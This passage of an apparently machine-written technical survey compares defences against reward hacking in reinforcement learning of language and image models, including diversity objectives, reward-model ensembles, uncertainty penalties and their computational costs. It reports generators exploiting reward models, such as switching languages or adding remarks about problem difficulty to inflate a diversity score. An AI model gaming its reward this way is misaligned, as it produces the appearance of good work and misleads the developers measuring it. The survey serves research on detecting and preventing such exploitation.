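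The ablations show why these restrictions matter. Training on diversity alone produced the most varied answers, but accuracy collapsed when the model used its roles. When quality and diversity were added with fixed weights, the results depended heavily on the diversity weight. A weight of 1 increased variety only modestly, while weights of 10 and 100 increased it much more but reduced accuracy under the roles. Li and colleagues had found that adding the two rewards worked almost as well as multiplying them, after they put both on a common scale.

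With the quality minimum, Qwen3-8B's average accuracy on seven general benchmarks rose from 62.9% to 73.2% with its reasoning mode off. Its semantic diversity on open-ended prompts rose from 0.132 to 0.482. The accuracy gain is hard to interpret because another model, GLM-4-9B, jumped from 21.8% to 84.9% on school mathematics after training on general prompts. That jump probably has more to do with giving answers in a form the grader accepts than with better arithmetic.

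Darling performed poorly on the same benchmarks. Training Qwen3-8B with Darling on the mixture of prompts used for *Forty Shades of Blue* reduced the model's average accuracy to 57.9%, and its accuracy on school mathematics from 84.5% to 63.5%. Training on the type of prompts that Li and colleagues had used left the average almost unchanged at 62.7%. The published comparison does not include Darling without the diversity term, so another part of the training could have caused the losses.

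The quality minimum did not always preserve quality. With reasoning switched on, Qwen3-8B's diversity on NoveltyBench rose from 0.258 to 0.800, but the benchmark's own quality score fell from 4.90 to 3.39. GLM-4-9B's quality score fell from 4.14 to 2.70. The design allows such losses because the minimum starts from the lowest of five scores for the original model's answers, and quality above the minimum adds progressively less reward. A learned reward model also sets and checks the minimum, so an answer that exploits that model can pass.

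Embedding distance can also miss a shared pattern. In one example, given a prompt for a well-received book that often appears in lists of the best books, the original model names *To Kill a Mockingbird* six times. The trained model names six different books, but four of the titles contain "night" or "midnight".

Other recent work on creative writing also combines diversity with a check on quality. *Improving Diversity in LLM Short Story Generation* (2026) makes diversity the main objective and sets minimum requirements for quality, including completeness and following the prompt. *CreativeInstruct* (2026) instead uses instruction tuning, which trains a model to imitate examples, so the model has no diversity score to exploit during training. The method increased semantic and structural diversity for most model families, and for three models it also scored highest on a reward model for writing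 quality.

### Adding only a diversity term

The GARDO ablation described earlier is the strongest support for the claim that diversity objectives reduce exploitation. Adding the diversity term raised a held-out preference score without lowering GenEval accuracy, although the term also changed the scale of the advantages.

The strongest result against diversity promotion as a defence comes from Li and colleagues' mathematics experiments. They replaced the classifier in their method, Darling, with a measure that scored an answer's diversity as the share of its four-word sequences that appeared in no other answer in the group. On general prompts, GPT-4o rated the resulting model about as highly as Darling, though the new model's answers had fewer distinct meanings. In mathematics, the generator exploited the new measure by switching languages or adding remarks about how difficult the problem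 was.

| Reward for the 4-billion-parameter model | Accuracy of one attempt | At least one correct in 128 |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 23.4% | 53.4% |
| Correctness × different word sequences | 22.5% | 54.5% |
| Correctness × different meanings | 26.9% | 61.0% |

Counting word sequences reduced accuracy only slightly, but it did so in three of the four competitions. In all three, the quality reward came from an exact check that the generator could not exploit, so the diversity term introduced an exploitable flaw.

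## What the defences cost in computation, extra losses and lost reward

Few papers measure how much computation these defences add. The survey *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) found that only some of the works it covers report both the hardware and the time used for training. Pan and colleagues and He and colleagues call their extra computation negligible, and Ahmed and colleagues claim large savings, but none of them publishes timings to support these claims. Most comparisons therefore have to use counts of networks, passes and parameters.

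### Memory and forward passes

Suppose a reward model has 7 billion weights, stored at two bytes each. One copy takes 14 GB and five separate copies take 70 GB. A Bayesian linear head on a 4,096-number embedding needs a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix to calculate its uncertainty. At four bytes per entry, the matrix takes about 67 MB, or 0.5% of the memory for one copy of the model.

A developer can train the five models one after another, which takes five times as long as training one but no more memory. During reinforcement learning, all five have to score every output. For a generator of the same size trained with GRPO, sampling an answer, running the reference model and scoring the answer each take roughly one forward pass of arithmetic, and updating the generator takes about three. Using five reward models instead of one therefore raises the total from about six passes to ten, an increase of two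 thirds. The running time should rise by less than that, because a generator produces one token at a time while a reward model processes the whole answer at once. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) also attributes most of the computational burden of reinforcement learning to sampling.

The next table compares the designs. The parameter counts are estimates for a 7-billion-parameter reward model with a 4,096-dimensional embedding, and the ensemble sizes are the ones the researchers used.

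| Design | Networks in memory | Passes per output | Parameters trained | Loss terms | Main settings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five reward models, different pretraining | 5 | 5 | 35 billion, including pretraining | Adds centring | Ensemble size, penalty weight |
| Five reward models, same pretraining | 5 | 5 | 35 billion | No change | Ensemble size, penalty weight |
| Eight low-rank adapters | 1, plus about 0.6 GB | 8 | 320 million | Adds centring and a pull towards the starting weights | Learning rate, weights of both terms |
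| Three linear heads on a trained network | 1 | 1 | 7 billion | No change | Number of heads |
| Twenty small heads on a frozen network | 1 | 1 | 11 million | Same as for adapters | Learning rate, weights of both terms |
| Dropout in a DPO model | 2 | 1 per network, plus 20 through the output layer | 7 billion | Uses the DPO loss | Learning rate, DPO weight, dropout rate |
| Bayesian linear head | 1, plus 67 MB | 1 | 4,096 | Adds a penalty on large weights | Learning rate, prior strength |
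| Quantile head on a frozen network | 1 | 1 | About 1 million | Uses the pinball loss | Number of quantiles, coverage level |
| GARDO | 3 besides the reward model | 3 besides the reward model's | None | Adds a KL penalty on suspect images | KL weight, share penalised, reset rules |

Adapters save memory but not scoring time, because each one changes the network's internal calculations and therefore needs its own pass. *RewardUQ* left out adapters and dropout when testing the largest networks because of the computation they require.

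Tuning multiplies the computation required. For each starting network, *RewardUQ* searched 27 combinations of settings each for the small heads and dropout, and nine each for the adapters and the Bayesian head. The weight of an uncertainty penalty may need less tuning, since Coste and colleagues found that most reasonable values worked well.

*Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* reports some of the few measured training times. Its two-billion-parameter reward model took 51 hours to train on four A40 graphics cards and used 12.68 GB of memory. Training ten linear heads on the frozen network then took 7 hours and used 6.12 GB. The heads trained for half as many steps, and each step took about 12 seconds instead of 45. The uncertainty estimate therefore added 14% to the training time, whereas training nine more full reward models would have added about 459 hours.

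Linear heads also add little computation to scoring. *PAIR* (2026) does not estimate uncertainty, but it rewards the individual steps of an AI agent by applying two linear layers to activations that a network has already computed. This takes about 0.2 milliseconds per reward, or 4 seconds for 20,000. The paper's estimate for the same number of rewards from a language-model judge is 2.8 hours.

A quantile head takes little computation to run, but calibrating its intervals uses up labels. Pan and colleagues set aside 20% of their training data for this, so the reward model did not learn from those ratings.

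Best-of-n sampling avoids training the generator but requires generating and scoring many answers each time someone uses it. In the experiment by Coste and colleagues, generating and scoring 12.5 million answers took about 700 hours on A100 GPUs, or 42 minutes per prompt.

### Why the most robust ensemble costs the most

In experiments by Eisenstein and colleagues, the ensembles that resisted exploitation best had members with different pretraining. Fine-tuning on 50,000 comparisons between two 500-token answers processes 50 million tokens, while pretraining might process 2 trillion, which is 40,000 times as many. Fine-tuning five reward models therefore takes very little computation compared with even one extra pretraining run, which is partly why Coste and colleagues fine-tuned copies of one pretrained model.

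Combining reward models that different developers have already published takes less computation than training new ones. But the four that Afrin and Shihab tested, from three model families, were equivalent to only about 1.5 independent models. If errors stayed as strongly correlated as more models were added, eight would be equivalent to 1.6 independent models, and no number of them would be equivalent to more than 1.8. Going from four models to eight would therefore double the memory and the scoring passes but increase the equivalent number of independent models by only 9%.

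These figures do not show whether mixing families helps, because both two-member ensembles in Afrin and Shihab's test came from a single family. Models from different developers also score on different scales, and aligning the scales requires separate calibration data.

Sharing one network removes most of the extra computation. Ahmed and colleagues trained three separate reward models for three epochs (full passes through the data) each, or nine in total, but their shared network with three heads needed only one epoch. *POETS* (2026) applies the same idea to several versions of the generator, which share a trunk, and reports a computational overhead of 7.7%.

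Sharing a frozen network among ensemble members reduces computation, but it limits how their predictions can differ because all the heads receive the same embedding. In *POETS*, adding members beyond eight brought no further benefit.

### The cost of measuring variety

Diversity objectives need several outputs for each prompt, but they often need no extra samples because GRPO already draws a group. GARDO, for example, measures diversity on the same 24 images it uses to compute advantages. For each prompt, DINOv3 embeds the 24 images, the two auxiliary scorers make 48 passes in total, and the method compares 276 pairs of embeddings, each comparison being little more than a dot product. Generating the images takes 240 passes through the generator, because each image needs ten denoising steps.

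Given these counts, the extra computation is plausibly small. He et al. report about 49 seconds per training step on eight A800 cards, including sampling, but do not give the time without the scorers or DINOv3. At that speed, a 2,000-step run takes 27 hours, or 218 card-hours.

Comparing outputs takes more computation when a network has to examine each pair. Li and colleagues trained a classifier to recognise answers with the same meaning. It would have to judge 28 pairs in a group of eight answers, and 276 in a group of 24. A diversity objective can also need answers from another model. *Forty Shades of Blue* scores five answers from the frozen original model for each prompt, although a developer can generate these once and reuse them.

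*RRC* (2026) measured how much training time comparisons can add. It trains language models on rewards based on rankings from a generative reward model, which writes out its judgement. The rankings measure quality rather than variety. One version increased training time by about a quarter, from 10.5 to 13.2 hours, and raised the win rate on the AlpacaEval 2 benchmark from 35.8% to 38.7%. Another version avoided most of the extra time by doing part of the work before training, and took 10.6 hours in total.

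If GARDO's image scorers had to rate each frame of an 80-frame video separately, each clip would need 160 auxiliary passes instead of two. But generating a clip also takes much more computation than generating an image, so the relative overhead might not grow. He et al. leave open whether GARDO would scale to video, because it depends on auxiliary reward models. *SHIFT* (2026) addresses reward hacking in video by updating the reward model adversarially as the generator trains, so it does not test GARDO's overhead.

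### Good outputs lost to caution

An uncertainty penalty suppresses unfamiliar good answers as well as unfamiliar exploits. In the three-output example at β = 0.02, a penalty of 0.2 on E raises the mean true reward from 0.14 to 0.90 when E is an exploit. If E were instead a good new answer with a true reward of 1.0, the generator would produce it 85% of the time without the penalty, and the mean true reward would be 0.98. With the penalty, the generator would almost never produce E, and the mean would fall to 0.90.

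The penalty raises reward by 0.76 if E is an exploit and lowers it by 0.09 if E is good, so it raises the average reward when the chance of an exploit is above about 10%. The threshold is low because A and B are already close to the best possible reward. If the known answers were mediocre, rejecting a good new one would lose more reward.

Taking the lowest score in an ensemble can be especially harmful, because one member's mistakenly low score is enough to reject a good output. Coste and colleagues acknowledge that this rule can reduce performance. In experiments by Eisenstein and colleagues, even the milder rule of subtracting the standard deviation from the mean slightly lowered most best-of-n win rates.

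Caution does not always reduce the average reward. *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* fine-tuned GPT-2, a small language model, 80 times with an ordinary KL penalty and 80 times with one whose weight increased with the variance among ten reward heads. Both versions used the heads' mean as the reward, with penalty weights chosen so that the fine-tuned models moved about equally far from the original.

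A separate reward model based on Llama 3 8B gave average scores of 0.31 with the ordinary penalty and 0.34 with the variance-based one, a difference that was not statistically significant. But the share of runs that ended up worse than the original generator fell from 29% to 5% with the variance-based penalty. According to the paper, poorly calibrated variances could make the penalty too strong or too weak.

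Diversity terms can also slow progress on the trained task. Rewarding different word sequences did so in the mathematics experiments by Li and colleagues, but GARDO's novelty score did not slow progress on either of its main tasks.

### Simpler ways to spend the budget

The memory for five 7-billion-parameter reward models could instead hold one with 32 billion parameters, which would take 64 GB. Coste and colleagues found that ensembles helped at every reward-model size they tested, but they did not compare an ensemble with a single model of the same total size. The results of Eisenstein and colleagues allow an approximate comparison. These are their judge's scores for assistant answers after reinforcement learning, where each ensemble has five members with different pretraining and uses their mean:

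| Reward | Total parameters | Score at β = 0.05 | Score at β = 0.025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five models of 220 million | 1.1 billion | 1.75 | 1.22 |
| One model of 770 million | 0.77 billion | 1.83 | 1.51 |
| Five models of 770 million | 3.85 billion | 2.10 | 2.29 |
| One model of 3 billion | 3 billion | 2.02 | 2.32 |

The single 770-million-parameter model did better than an ensemble of five small ones, with 30% fewer parameters in total. The 3-billion-parameter model roughly matched an ensemble of five medium-sized ones, also with fewer parameters. A developer who can obtain a larger pretrained model should try it before building an ensemble. But the T5 judge may share more errors with the larger reward models, which would make them look better than they are.

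A stronger KL penalty needs almost no extra computation if training already uses a reference model, but it can hold back learning, as it did for the single reward models of Coste and colleagues. He and colleagues measured the cost on their counting task after 2,000 steps:

| Training method | One to nine objects | Ten objects |
|---|---|---|
| Original generator | 28% | 1% |
| GRPO, β = 0.04 | 41% | 9% |
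| GRPO, β = 0.01 | 56% | 27% |
| GRPO, no KL penalty | 77% | 28% |
| GARDO, β = 0.04 | 77% | 38% |

With a penalty weight of β = 0.04 on every image, the generator made only about a quarter of the progress it made without a penalty. GARDO applied the same weight to a small share of the images and lost none of the progress on the trained task. Longer training might have narrowed the gap, but it would also have required more computation.

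Stopping earlier saves computation. The last 800 steps of GARDO's text-rendering run improved reading accuracy but slightly lowered picture quality, and at 49 seconds per step they took about 87 GPU-hours. A developer needs a held-out judge that can detect this decline to choose when to stop. Stopping also cannot remove an exploit the generator has already learned.

Fresh labels can correct errors in the reward model, including those that every member of an ensemble shares. In the four-round experiment by Wolf and colleagues, a single reward model trained on the pooled labels did at least as well as the ensemble and used a quarter as many scoring passes. At one minute per comparison, human raters would need about 17 hours to supply the 1,000 labels for each round.

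Retraining the reward model requires further computation. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* describes full retraining during reinforcement learning as too computationally demanding and updates only the reward head. Updating the head can reweight features that the network already represents, but it cannot add new ones.
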